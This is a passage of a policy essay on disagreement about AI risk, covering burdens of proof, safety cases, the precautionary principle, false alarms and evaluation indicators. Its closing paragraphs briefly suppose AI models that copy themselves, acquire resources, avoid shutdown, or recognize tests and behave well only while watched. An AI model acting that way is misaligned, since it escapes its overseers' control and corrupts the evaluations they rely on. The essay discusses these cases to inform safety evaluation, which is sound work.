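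Yampolskiy admits that this is a very high standard. He compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and thinks it would be even harder to meet for AGI. He writes that the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", which means that no developer could meet the original standard. But every developer could meet this weaker one, since a system with a one-in-a-million chance of behaving safely would pass.

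Nobody can prove that any technology is completely safe. Drug companies run trials and still discover rare side effects after approval. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a catastrophic failure would happen no more than roughly once in a billion flight hours. They can do this partly because they understand how the parts fail. AI developers don't understand their systems nearly as well. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million runs, they would need about three million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested.

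The offshore oil industry has a more practical standard. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required operators to submit a "safety case". This is a documented argument that the risks of a particular installation are acceptably low, and the regulator can reject it. AI developers could submit a safety case for a particular model and use. This standard doesn't demand proof, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who put the danger at 0.1 percent will disagree about that with people who put it at 20 percent.

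Yampolskiy also appeals to a version of the precautionary principle that calls for preventive measures even when harm is unlikely and its link to the activity is weak. He suggests considering a temporary moratorium on AGI research, but not on other AI research. Applied consistently, the principle could also forbid the moratorium, because delaying AGI carries its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor instead start from the assumption that people who want to restrict others must justify it. It makes more sense for the burden of proof to depend on how restrictive the measure is. It is reasonable to require a developer to test a powerful model before releasing it even if the danger is unlikely, but people who want to halt a whole field should need much better evidence.

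### How the lessons can do harm

Calling skeptics deniers is the most obvious way to misuse the climate precedent. Yampolskiy wants people to call out AI risk denial, and Baum suggests spreading messages such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". But Baum also warns that criticism can make people building AI less willing to listen to safety advice and give the critic a reputation for negativity or for wanting to restrict free speech, and that a professional contrarian may enjoy it. Yampolskiy also collected dozens of insults that skeptics use, including "fearmongers", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". Field observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal.

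Calling skeptics "deniers" can also distort the evidence about what researchers believe. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers think AI is dangerous. If half of the other 40 keep quiet for fear of the label, apparent agreement among those who speak rises to 75 percent without any new evidence about AI. Outsiders who suspect that skeptics are keeping quiet will discount the agreement, even if it later becomes real.

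Polarization is another danger. Baum notes that people who reject climate science are mainly those who think government regulation is generally bad, although someone can consistently accept the science and oppose the regulation. He advised keeping AI nonpartisan and was encouraged that early AI bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties. AI safety still has some bipartisan support in 2026. Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but a Republican proposed Utah's AI safety bill, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Comparing AI with climate change could make the division worse, because Americans who distrust climate policy may come to distrust AI safety as well. Facts about expert opinion seem less divisive than this comparison. In Većkalov and colleagues' experiment, telling people about the scientific consensus corrected right-leaning people's estimates of it slightly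 more than other people's, probably because theirs had been further off.

False alarms are harder to avoid, because even good precautions produce them. Suppose a government correctly takes precautions against ten independent risks, each with a 5 percent chance of being real. The chance that none of them is real is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. The public would probably see ten warnings in a row come to nothing, and might ignore the eleventh. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and skeptics still cite the episode. People who give warnings can limit the damage to their credibility by stating how likely they think the harm is, because a 5 percent estimate, unlike a prediction of certain disaster, isn't refuted when nothing happens.

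### Methods for a real disagreement

Since researchers disagree about AI, methods that help people disagree productively may be more useful than methods for defending a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed anyone's estimate of the risk, but it identified what each side expected to see by 2030.

The next step would be to agree on indicators and what to do if they appear. For example, both sides could choose an independent evaluator and a test of whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They could agree that if a model passes, its developer will stop using it outside a secure environment until the evaluator is satisfied with the safeguards. They would have to settle the details in advance, because otherwise skeptics could dismiss an alarming result as contrived, as they have with some of the shutdown experiments,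 and worried researchers could dismiss a reassuring one as deception.

Good indicators make it less likely that the harm will come before the evidence. In the earlier example, the chance of that was 50 percent, and the best choice was to act now, at an expected total cost of 35 (10 for the precaution and 25 for the losses it doesn't prevent). If indicators reduced the chance to 10 percent, waiting would become the best choice, at an expected cost of about 28. The indicators would therefore be worth up to about 7, not much less than the precaution costs. Skeptics could support them because they make it safer to wait, and worried people because they might provide a warning.

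Whether testing can reveal dangerous AI systems depends on whether they misbehave visibly before they learn to deceive, a point on which Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. If the systems misbehave first, evaluators have a good chance of catching them. If a system can recognize a test and behave well until it is over, good results would falsely reassure people, and evaluators would also need a way to examine what happens inside the model.
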